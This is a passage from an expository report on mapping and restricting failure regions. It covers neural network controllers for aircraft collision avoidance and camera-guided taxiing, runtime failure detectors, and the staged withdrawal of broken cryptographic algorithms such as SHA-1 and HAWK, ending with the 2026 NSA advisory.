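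Each entry on the list is a counterexample to the specification that the network must agree with the table, and the restriction on the network follows automatically from that entry. The guarantee covers only agreement with the table, so if the table's own advisories lead to a collision, the Safety Net will reproduce them. Like Bak and Tran's proofs, the guarantee also applies to rounded inputs.

Christensen and colleagues warn that a full-scale version would be far larger. Each HorizontalCAS network covers only 53,792 grid points because both aircraft are fixed at 200 ft/s, whereas the full range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion. The researchers also suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle to remove the artificial jump at 180 degrees that probably caused Bak and Tran's fourth counterexample.

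In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle to proving closed-loop properties, because current tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and physics of realistic autonomous vehicles. Bak and Tran's method avoids part of this problem because it only runs the network, so it works equally well on large networks. But it has to run the network on every relevant grid cell, and the number of cells multiplies with each additional input. That is manageable for two aircraft described by a handful of numbers, but not for a controller whose input is a camera image with thousands of pixels.

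## Neural networks: measuring and listing the whole failure region

A counterexample proves that a neural network can fail, but it does not show whether the failure is confined to one point or fills most of the input space. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) checked several small networks with five inputs each against the same specification. One network violated it across about 8 to 13% of its input space, and another across 92 to 96%. Most verification tools would label both "unsafe". An engineer who wants to restrict such a network instead of discarding it needs to know how large the failure region is and where it lies.

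### Counting the unsafe inputs

Marzari and colleagues posed this as the problem of counting the inputs in a given range for which a network violates a specification. Dividing that count by the total number of inputs in the range gives the violation rate.

Their exact method uses an ordinary verification tool to check whether any input in a piece of the input space breaks the specification, and whether any satisfies it. The piece is wholly safe if no input breaks the specification and wholly unsafe if none satisfies it. If the piece contains both kinds of input, the method cuts it in half and repeats both checks on each half. Once no mixed pieces remain, it adds up the sizes of the unsafe ones.

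One example is a network with two neurons whose only input, x, is a whole number from 0 to 15. Its output is max(0, x − 5) − 2 × max(0, x − 8), and the specification is that the output is never positive.

1. The full range is mixed, because x = 0 gives 0 and x = 8 gives 3. Cut it into 0–7 and 8–15, which are both mixed too.
2. Cut 0–7 into 0–3, which is safe, and 4–7, which is mixed. Cut 4–7 into 4–5, which is safe, and 6–7, which is unsafe.
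3. Cut 8–15 into 12–15, which is safe, and 8–11, which is mixed. Cut 8–11 into 8–9, which is unsafe, and 10–11, which is mixed.
4. Test the last two inputs separately. The output is 1 at x = 10, which is unsafe, and 0 at x = 11, which is safe.

The unsafe inputs are 6 to 10, so the violation rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

The method examined 13 pieces, so testing all 16 input values would have been about as quick. If the input had a million possible values and the failures still formed one block, the method would need only about 80 pieces. But this advantage shrinks as the number of input variables grows, because the boundary of the failure region goes from two points, with one variable, to a surface that cuts through a great many pieces.

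Checking whether a network has any violations is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violations is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their exact method took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five inputs.

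They therefore also developed a method that estimates the number of violations. It samples violations, cuts the input space so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the exact method can count the remaining violations, then doubles that count once for every cut. Each violation has a 50% chance of being kept at each cut, so the estimate is correct on average, even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly.

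A single run may still overestimate the violation rate. To obtain a minimum rate, the method reduces each estimate by about 1.4% (a factor of 2^0.02) and takes the lowest of 350 runs. The probability that one reduced estimate exceeds the true rate is only guaranteed to be at most 2^−0.02, or 98.6%. But the lowest estimate exceeds the true rate only if all 350 do, and the probability of that is at most 2^−7, or 0.8%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives a maximum violation rate.

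For one of the ACAS Xu networks, the method bounded the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. The specification was that "clear of conflict" never receives the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The check is open-loop, so the violation rate is not a rate of near-collisions.

### Listing regions by sampling

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists the safe and unsafe regions of a network's input space, which a violation rate does not show. The method draws 3,500 random inputs from a piece of the input space. It lists the piece as safe if all of them satisfy the specification and as unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it cuts the piece in half and samples again, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

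If less than 99.5% of a piece were safe, the probability that 3,500 random inputs from it would all be safe would be below 0.995^3500, or about 1 in 40 million. Even for a list of 10,000 pieces, the probability of wrongly including any such piece is well under 0.1%. This gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every listed piece is safe.

On a network with two inputs, the method took 0.4 seconds to find 78.5% of the space safe. The exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1%. For an ACAS Xu network, the method listed 2,462 safe regions in 27 seconds.

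Up to 0.5% of a "safe" piece may still fail, so a list of these pieces does not certify safety. The same error does much less harm in a list of unsafe pieces, because a restriction based on that list would only forbid a few safe inputs. Every violation found by sampling is also a counterexample.

### Vertical collision avoidance

These methods are all open-loop checks. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, connect such checks to the behaviour of the closed loop. They start with a set of rules that leaves the controller some choice, and a proof that any controller obeying the rules keeps the physical system safe indefinitely. For a car following another, the rules always allow full braking, and allow any other action only if full braking could still prevent a crash when the controller next acts. A program then checks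 whether the network obeys the rules in every state that the proof covers. If it does, the proof applies to the network.

A network can break a rule without causing a crash, because the rules may be stricter than necessary. An analyst still has to confirm the failure by following the system forward from the state where the network broke the rule.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that tell pilots to climb or descend. As in ACAS Xu, the previous advisory determines which network runs. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, relative heights up to 8,000 feet, and 6 to 40 seconds until a near-collision. Six of the eight networks were unsafe:

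| Previous advisory | Result | Regions containing counterexamples | Time to find the first | Time for the full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | – | 21 min |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | – | 17 min |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 2 min | 5.5 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5 min | 5.2 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 58 min | 4.1 h |
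| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 22 min | 4.9 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 83 min | 3.7 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 32 min | 4.5 h |

For each of the six, the paper gives an encounter that ends in a near-collision. In one, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses the advisory to a descent, and the near-collision follows six seconds later.

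Each listed region is a piece of the input space in which the network reduces to a single linear formula. These regions vary in size, and they may contain harmless states because a region needs only one counterexample to be listed. The number of regions therefore does not measure the size of the failure region, and together the regions over-approximate the set of states in which the network breaks the rules.

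The two safe results hold only for intruders in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks too. The analysis also ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. An operator could not make the system safe by relying on these two networks alone, because one of the unsafe networks takes over as soon as the advisory changes to a climb or descent.

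The full list was more useful for a cruise control network that chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues used the list to retrain the network twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs inside the listed regions. The retrained network was provably safe except when the car was almost touching the one in front. They used the list of remaining failures to propose a small restriction, leaving those states to an emergency braking system.

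### Larger networks and less exact answers

Since 2025, researchers have mostly handled larger networks by giving up some exactness. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, compared three kinds of method for listing the inputs for which vertical collision avoidance networks output one particular advisory. Listing these inputs poses the same computational problem as listing a failure region, although they are not one.

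The exact method took 6,352 seconds on average and produced 131 pieces. A second method, which may miss part of the region but never lists an input outside it, covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds. The researchers' own sampling method covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, but 0.06% of the volume it listed was outside the region. Both approximations used 15 pieces, which would be much easier to write into an operating rule.

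On a harder aerospace control task, the exact method could not handle the network. The method with guaranteed pieces reached only 78.7% coverage after 11 minutes, using 1,002 pieces, while sampling reached 90% in about a minute with 136 pieces.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends a method with firm guarantees to networks that process images, including images partly hidden by a sticker. But *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) treats exact listing as intractable even for small networks, and uses sampling to find failure regions for retraining. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes this kind of exact analysis as computationally infeasible for language models, which have millions or billions of parameters.

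### A small region with heavy traffic

A violation rate measures the share of the input space in which a network fails, not how often it fails in actual use. A network that fails throughout 1% of its input space and nowhere else will fail in 30% of real encounters if 30% of them fall in that region. A second network that fails throughout 20% of the space will fail in only 0.1% of encounters if one in a thousand falls in its failure region. A buyer who compared violation rates would choose the first network, although it fails 300 times as often in use.

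Marzari and colleagues (2023) suggest that the violation rate can serve as a probability of failure, but their illustration assumes that every input is equally likely, which is not true of real air traffic. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that higher aircraft tend to fly faster, and that eastbound and westbound aircraft use different assigned altitudes. Engineers therefore test collision avoidance systems on simulated encounters drawn from models of real traffic. The models developed before ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

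The violation rate also depends on the range the analyst chooses. If Teuber and colleagues had included relative heights up to 16,000 feet, and the networks had been safe at all the added heights, every violation rate would have halved without any change to the networks.

To estimate how often a network fails in use, an engineer needs the list of regions and traffic data. The engineer multiplies the share of traffic that enters each region by the share of that traffic that fails, then adds the results. The estimate is valid only while traffic stays similar to the traffic in the data. It doesn't predict the failure rate under attack, because an attacker can choose an input from the failure region every time, however small the region is.

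A simulation may rarely reach a failure region, even a large one. Teuber and colleagues trained a zeppelin controller that flew 30,000 simulated steps in random winds without a crash, yet the analysis found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Those actions cause trouble only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the simulation. Whether to restrict the controller depends on how often such sequences occur in real wind and how bad a crash would be.

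### Undecided pieces

Most analyses of realistic networks leave some pieces undecided, meaning proved neither safe nor unsafe, and a report should give their share separately. Suppose that 90% of traffic falls in pieces proved safe, 2% in pieces proved to fail throughout, and 8% in undecided pieces. The failure rate in use is then between 2% and 10%. Someone arguing that the system fails often can claim only a 2% failure rate, while someone arguing that it is safe enough must allow for 10%.

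*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* produces such a range by weighting each piece by how likely its inputs are. For one ACAS Xu network, it put the probability of a safe output between 92.3% and 97.2%, assuming the inputs follow a bell curve. At least 2.8% of inputs drawn from that curve therefore break the specification, and another 4.9% fall in undecided pieces.

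The method always splits the most probable undecided piece next. This order is sensible for planning a restriction, because an hour of computing on a piece where inputs often fall can reopen more of the system's normal use than an hour on a large piece where they rarely do.

When the analysis has gone far enough, the remaining undecided pieces lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Forbidding them adds a thin margin to the proved failure region, which does little harm if a reliable backup can take over there. For networks that control a rocket landing, however, the same method left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided. A rule that forbade 65% of normal operation because it was undecided would be mainly a precaution.

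## A camera-guided aircraft: blocking the failure region during operation

Bak and Tran's grid search is impractical for a network that takes camera images as input, since even a small image contains about 200,000 numbers. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) avoided this problem in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, and mapped the states from which an aircraft steered along a runway by a neural network runs off it. In later studies, they and a colleague used such maps to train a detector that recognises dangerous images and hands control to a fallback. The detector applies the restriction automatically, but it is also a neural network and misses some failures.

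### From images to three numbers

The aircraft is a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. A camera on its right wing feeds a network called TaxiNet, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. The specification requires the aircraft to stay within 10 m of the centreline, because beyond that it leaves the runway.

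Boeing had developed an experimental system of this kind, and Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, had already used a flight simulator to find conditions that took it off the runway. These were individual counterexamples. To get the whole failure region, Chakraborty and Bansal relied on the fact that on a given runway, at a given time and in given weather, the image depends only on where the aircraft is and which way it points. Three numbers describe that: the distance from the centreline, the distance along the runway and the heading. The method then works as follows:

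1. Lay a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over the three numbers, which gives about a million states.
2. At each point, have the simulator draw the image that the camera would record, run the network on it and store the steering command.
3. Give each state a value, the closest the aircraft will come to the edge of the runway if it starts there. The value is zero or negative if the aircraft runs off. A numerical solver works backward from the edge, using the stored commands.
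4. Collect the states whose value is zero or negative. They form the failure region.

This took about 6.5 hours, mostly spent drawing images. Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days. Random simulation is a quicker way to find a first failure. One rare type of failure appeared after 145 runs on average, or about 15 minutes of computing.

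The computed region is an approximation, not a strict proof, because the solver interpolates between grid points. It may include some safe states and omit some failing ones. An engineer can check any particular state by simulating a run from it. If the run fails, it is a counterexample for the simulated aircraft, but it applies to a real one only if the simulator's images resemble the real runway closely enough.

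### What misled the network

Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation for a hypothetical network that always estimates position and heading perfectly. The aircraft still ran off the runway from some starting states near the edge, so better vision alone would not prevent those failures. The real network's estimation errors caused the rest.

On one stretch of runway in the morning, the network mistook a painted marking at the side for the centreline and steered off. When the researchers covered the marking in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see. On another stretch it failed only at night, because the network could no longer detect the centreline. The failure region was also larger to the right of the centreline, where a camera on the right wing sees less of the runway.

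An operator could not turn these findings into a simple rule. For example, restricting the system to daylight would prevent the second failure but not the first.

### A detector trained on failing images

The aircraft gets its position from the network, whose estimates are often wrong inside the failure region, so looking up its position and heading on the map is not a reliable way to decide when to stop using the network. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, therefore trained a second network to recognise failing states from the image alone. They computed 12 failure regions, covering three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. For each region, they drew 20,000 images and labelled an image as failing if its state lay inside the region.

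These labels reflect what happens to the aircraft, which the size of the network's error does not reliably predict. In some states TaxiNet made a large error that later steering corrected, while in others a small error grew until the aircraft ran off. Gupta and colleagues also trained five versions of TaxiNet and treated disagreement among them as a warning, but in some failing states all five gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) acknowledges that networks that estimate their own uncertainty have a similar weakness, because the estimate will be inaccurate in unusual conditions and the network could misguide the aircraft with high confidence.

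Anyone with the simulator can recompute the failure region and check it against simulated runs. But the detector that enforces the restriction has only learned which images tend to come from that region, and there is no proof that it will classify a new image correctly.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Gupta and colleagues tested the detector at 5 p.m., a time of day not included in its training, on the three training runways and on runways at Newark and San Francisco. It caught between 90% and 97% of the failing images, depending on the runway and the weather. Whenever it flagged an image, the fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. On one runway, this cut the share of starting states that ended in failure from 25.75% to 18.24%.

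Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, then tried to guarantee a limit on the misses. They ran a new detector on failing images held out from its training and set its threshold so that it should catch at least 99.5% of such images. The detector then flagged every image with an estimated failure probability of about 2% or more. They also replaced the grid with a neural network that approximates the failure region, so the map was partly learned too.

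The table gives the results for evening images under a clear sky, first with an ordinary threshold of 50% and then with the calibrated one:

| Runway | Used in training | Failing images caught | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 98.8% → 99.5% | 95.3% → 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.4% → 99.9% | 97.5% → 94.3% |
| Eielson | Yes | 98.1% → 99.2% | 99.1% → 98.8% |
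| Newark | No | 95.3% → 98.1% | 94.9% → 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.4% → 99.9% | 84.8% → 72.3% |

At Newark the calibrated detector missed 1.9% of failing images, nearly four times the intended 0.5%. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same mix as the calibration images, which included neither Newark nor any evening scenes. At San Francisco the detector missed almost no failing images but raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all images. Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration set raised the average catch rate to 99.5%, but accuracy at San Francisco fell further, to 67%.

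The misses are also unevenly spread. Many lie near the edge of the failure region, where two almost identical images can have different outcomes. Others involve yellow lines, which confuse TaxiNet and did not appear on any of the training runways. The detector checks 25 images a second, so it can often make up for a single miss, but on a runway with yellow lines it may miss one image after another.

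With the new detector and the same slowing fallback, the share of failing states fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a useful reduction that still left more than half of the failure region. Retraining TaxiNet on failing images shrank the region by 20%, although the retrained network did worse in some states.

A cruder restriction could cover part of what the detector misses. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors that check for expected operating conditions, for inputs unlike the training data, and for odd behaviour inside the model. The first kind could allow TaxiNet only on runways and at times of day for which engineers have calibrated the detector. The crew could enforce that rule without a neural network because they know which airport they are at.

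### Hazards discovered after deployment

Engineers can repeat the search for failures whenever a controller or its surroundings change, and some searches are quick. In a lane-keeping case study, researchers found counterexamples for three neural controllers within minutes. Their method can find failures even in a controller that normally performs as well as a conventional one. Because the method accounts for the car's ability to sense the road ahead, it raises fewer false alarms about bends that the car would never meet without warning.

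Updating the restriction is harder. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a method that sorts recorded failures into types and gives the list to a monitor. In one demonstration, the monitor detected a known type of failure as it developed, and a simpler planner took over and prevented a collision. While a robot is running, *AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator show it an image of a new situation to avoid. Both methods depend on learned judgements, as TaxiNet's detector does.

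Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, restore a safety proof instead. A barrier certificate covers only the unsafe states that engineers knew about when they computed it. If a new obstacle appears on a mining vehicle's route, the old certificate no longer shows that the vehicle is safe. They draw a box around the obstacle, usually about twice its size, and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first adjust only the last layer of the network that represents the certificate, which is a quick calculation. If that fails, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both for the box alone. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

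They tested this on four small control problems, such as a pendulum, adding five obstacles one at a time, and every repair succeeded. The first repair on each problem took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and most later ones took less than a minute and a half. Retraining the whole system succeeded within two hours in only three cases. The repair was 17.3 times faster on average in those three, but only 3.5 times faster in one. The repaired controllers scored 16.2% lower on their original tasks than the controllers they replaced.

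Unlike TaxiNet's detector, a repaired controller comes with a proof that it avoids the new hazard. The proof assumes that the model of how the system moves is accurate and that the sensors have already located the obstacle. A vehicle that discovers the obstacle while moving also needs something safe to do until the repair is finished.

### A boundary the machine can observe

A machine's sensors cannot detect some hazards. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which overrides actions it predicts will be unsafe, was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed in 85% of trials with only an ordinary camera, but succeeded in all 20 trials when a thermal camera was added.

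In a second task, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill only after it had started. Using the camera alone, the robot's model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it made that mistake only once in 50 trials.

If a filter cannot distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, it has to block both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves a lower bound on how many safe actions such a filter must block. It sorts recorded situations and actions into groups that the filter treats alike. Suppose 1,000 recorded actions were safe, and 200 of them fall into groups that also contain an unsafe action. A filter that blocks every recorded unsafe action must then also block at least those 200 safe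 ones, wherever its threshold is set. A second network that reads the original image may recover details that the first network discarded, but not details that the camera never recorded.

A machine can therefore enforce a boundary reliably only if its sensors measure the quantities that define the boundary. The reactors' automatic protection could do this because its detectors measured the oscillation itself. The taxiing aircraft's boundary is defined in metres and degrees, which the camera shows only indirectly. Chakraborty and colleagues also simulated a fallback that steers by a noisy position signal, such as GPS, and it greatly reduced the failure region. An aircraft with that signal could check its position against the computed map, with a margin for the noise, and would not need a learned detector, but there would also be less reason to steer it by camera.

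### A fallback that still works at handover

Detecting danger helps only if the fallback can still prevent the failure. Wang and colleagues' general guarantee for safety filters requires the system to start in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.

TaxiNet's slowing fallback often falls short of this. At 25 images a second, slowing by 0.01 m/s per flagged image gives a deceleration of only 0.25 m/s², so the aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. If it points 10 degrees away from the centreline and does not turn back, it drifts 8.7 m sideways in that distance and leaves the runway unless it starts slowing within 1.3 m of the centreline. This is probably one reason so much of the failure region remained. Braking at 2 m/s² would stop the aircraft in 6.25 m, and it would drift about 1.1 m sideways.

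Some systems cannot just stop when something goes wrong, so their normal controller has to keep an escape route open in advance. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that does this. In one simulation, it ensures that a drone landing by camera always has a path to abort and fly away. In another, it slows the vehicle and keeps it within reach of one recovery area until the controller has found a safe way across a road to the next. Both simulations assume an error-free monitor.

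Control must therefore pass to the fallback while the fallback still works, which may be well before the failure. The car travelling at 30 m/s, for example, had to begin full braking at least 56.25 m from the obstacle.

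## Broken cryptographic algorithms: withdrawal in stages and the problem of disclosure

In cryptography, a demonstrated failure ends permission to use a system more directly than in any other field. Standards bodies publish lists of approved algorithms and remove an algorithm once someone has broken it, usually in stages, ending the most exposed uses first. Because removing an algorithm from millions of devices takes years, cryptographers have to switch to a replacement while the old system still works.

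### Two files with the same hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash, which serves as a fingerprint. A digital signature covers a document's hash instead of the document itself. If two different files have the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. A fraudster who created two contracts with the same hash could get a manager to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other, which has ten times the price.

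Collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash, must exist because there are infinitely many possible files and only finitely many hashes. The specification therefore requires that nobody can find one. A colliding pair proves that somebody has found one, and anyone can check it in a second by computing both hashes. The pair is a complete failure certificate, but it doesn't necessarily reveal how the finder produced it.

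Longer hashes should make collisions harder to find. Suppose a toy function gives every file a number from 0 to 9,999. Among about 120 files, there is an even chance that at least two match, because 120 files form more than 7,000 pairs. Finding a match for one particular file takes about 7,000 tries for the same chance. SHA-1, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed in the 1990s, produces 160-bit hashes, so finding a collision should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts, and finding a match for a given file about 2¹⁶⁰.

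### From a calculation in 2005 to retirement in 2030

In 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find a SHA-1 collision in fewer than 2⁶⁹ steps, at least 2,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ implied by the function's claimed strength. The attack was still too expensive for anyone to run. In 2006, before anyone had produced an actual collision, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

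In February 2017, Marc Stevens and colleagues at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash. Finding it took about nine quintillion (9 × 10¹⁸) hash computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics chip. They withheld the code for 90 days after publishing the files. By 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin had produced a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the forger chooses how each file begins, and put the computing cost at about $45,000.

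In December 2022, NIST set 31 December 2030 as the final date for retiring SHA-1. That is 25 years after the theoretical attack and almost 14 years after the published collision.

### Why some uses outlived others

NIST's guidance on replacing algorithms gives each use of an algorithm its own status. The main ones are:

- **Acceptable:** NIST knows of no security risk in this use.
- **Deprecated:** users may continue, but they accept some risk.
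- **Legacy use:** users may process data that somebody protected earlier, such as by checking an old signature, but may not protect new data.
- **Disallowed:** users may no longer protect data this way.

SHA-1 has held all four:

| Use of SHA-1 | Status |
|---|---|
| Signing new documents | Acceptable through 2010, deprecated from 2011 to 2013, then disallowed with a few exceptions |
| Checking existing signatures | Legacy use since 2011 |
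| Authenticating messages with a secret key | Acceptable for years after the collision, with retirement due by the end of 2030 |

The withdrawal began with new signatures because a forger can prepare two colliding files before asking anyone to sign one. If an honest person wrote and signed a document years ago, the forger would have to find a different file with the same hash, which the known attacks do not make practical. Anyone checking an old signature still needs evidence of when it was made, since a forger could backdate a new one. Message authentication mixes a secret key into the hash, so an attacker without the key cannot compute the hashes needed to search for a collision.

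The published collision therefore justified different restrictions on different uses of the function. A single withdrawal date for all uses would have either made old signed records impossible to check or left new signatures exposed for longer.

Outside government, the major browser makers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from websites in early 2017. Git, which stores the history of software projects, kept SHA-1 for the time being but added a check that rejects files with signs of the known attacks. Like the taxiing aircraft's detector, this check catches only failures similar to those its makers knew about.

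### HAWK, withdrawn in a day

HAWK is a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if they were large enough. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. Its designers had submitted it to NIST as a possible standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

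On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) credits the attack to researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview. One researcher worked with the model, which needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), people mostly managed the project and checked computations, and contributed little cryptographic expertise.

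Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits therefore cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, close to the number of hash computations used to find the SHA-1 collision. Larger keys can restore lost strength, but they make a scheme slower, and HAWK had been attractive for its performance. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

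They could act quickly partly because the result was easy to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that the attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK. Anyone with the code could confirm that it recovered keys and signed messages. Anthropic's other result, an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, was harder to confirm. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that this attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Green notes that a computer-checked proof can help with such a claim, but experts must still judge whether the theorem matches the claim.

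Withdrawing HAWK was also easy because no production system used it. There were no old signatures to keep checking and no devices to replace, so it didn't need a deprecated or legacy status. NIST also expects some candidates to fail. The Quantum Insider reports that researchers broke an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is already moving to new algorithms and still choosing among them.

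### A warning without a named algorithm

Four months later, AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and withheld almost everything about them. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It attributed part of the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, and said that these and quantum computers together posed "a significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US agencies said the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

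On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

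Many people confused these findings with papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin writes that the lattice result has little immediate practical relevance unless an attacker owns a quantum computer larger than the universe. More generally, Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a standard built on it. Outsiders could not tell whether the new findings had weakened an assumption or broken a standard. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes the rumours that resulted, including fears that banks would be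 vulnerable within days or weeks.

### Acting on a certificate that nobody can inspect

Engineers tried to work out which algorithms were affected from the NSA's technical advice. Most secure connections rely on RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or on elliptic curves, which allow shorter keys. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but still permitted RSA with 3,072-bit keys in some roles. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that the widely used 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

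Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the same list would probably have appeared without any new attack. This is a good reason to treat Valsorda's conclusion as a guess. But Hurst and Valsorda both recommended protecting connections with a post-quantum algorithm first and then replacing the signatures.

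They could agree because the move was already under way and made sense whichever algorithm had failed. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical, and later upgrades won't protect the recorded copy. Large organisations also change slowly. The US government set a deadline of December 2009 for securing its domain names with digital signatures, and Hurst notes that NIST can still find unsigned federal domains almost seventeen years later.

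The hidden details matter more for deciding how fast to move and what to use in the meantime. If the 256-bit curves have failed, switching to RSA for a year is a sensible stopgap, but if RSA has failed, the same switch would make things worse. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and first told people to assume that anything using RSA or the curves was affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he then retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines". People who don't know the failure region have to over-approximate it, and here the over-approximation covered most of the internet's public-key cryptography.

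Some users have less need to hurry than others. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, whereas he is not very concerned about who can read his shopping history by then. In response to the US warning, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) referred organisations to its existing timetable. Hurst summarises the timetable as finishing the most important work by the start of 2031, with a measured approach for most users.

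### How much a government's word adds

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's confirmation is good evidence that the warning did not come from misreading the lattice papers. It is weaker as a second check of the mathematics, because he did not say publicly what the NCSC had examined. The fact that two companies found weaknesses separately is better evidence, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

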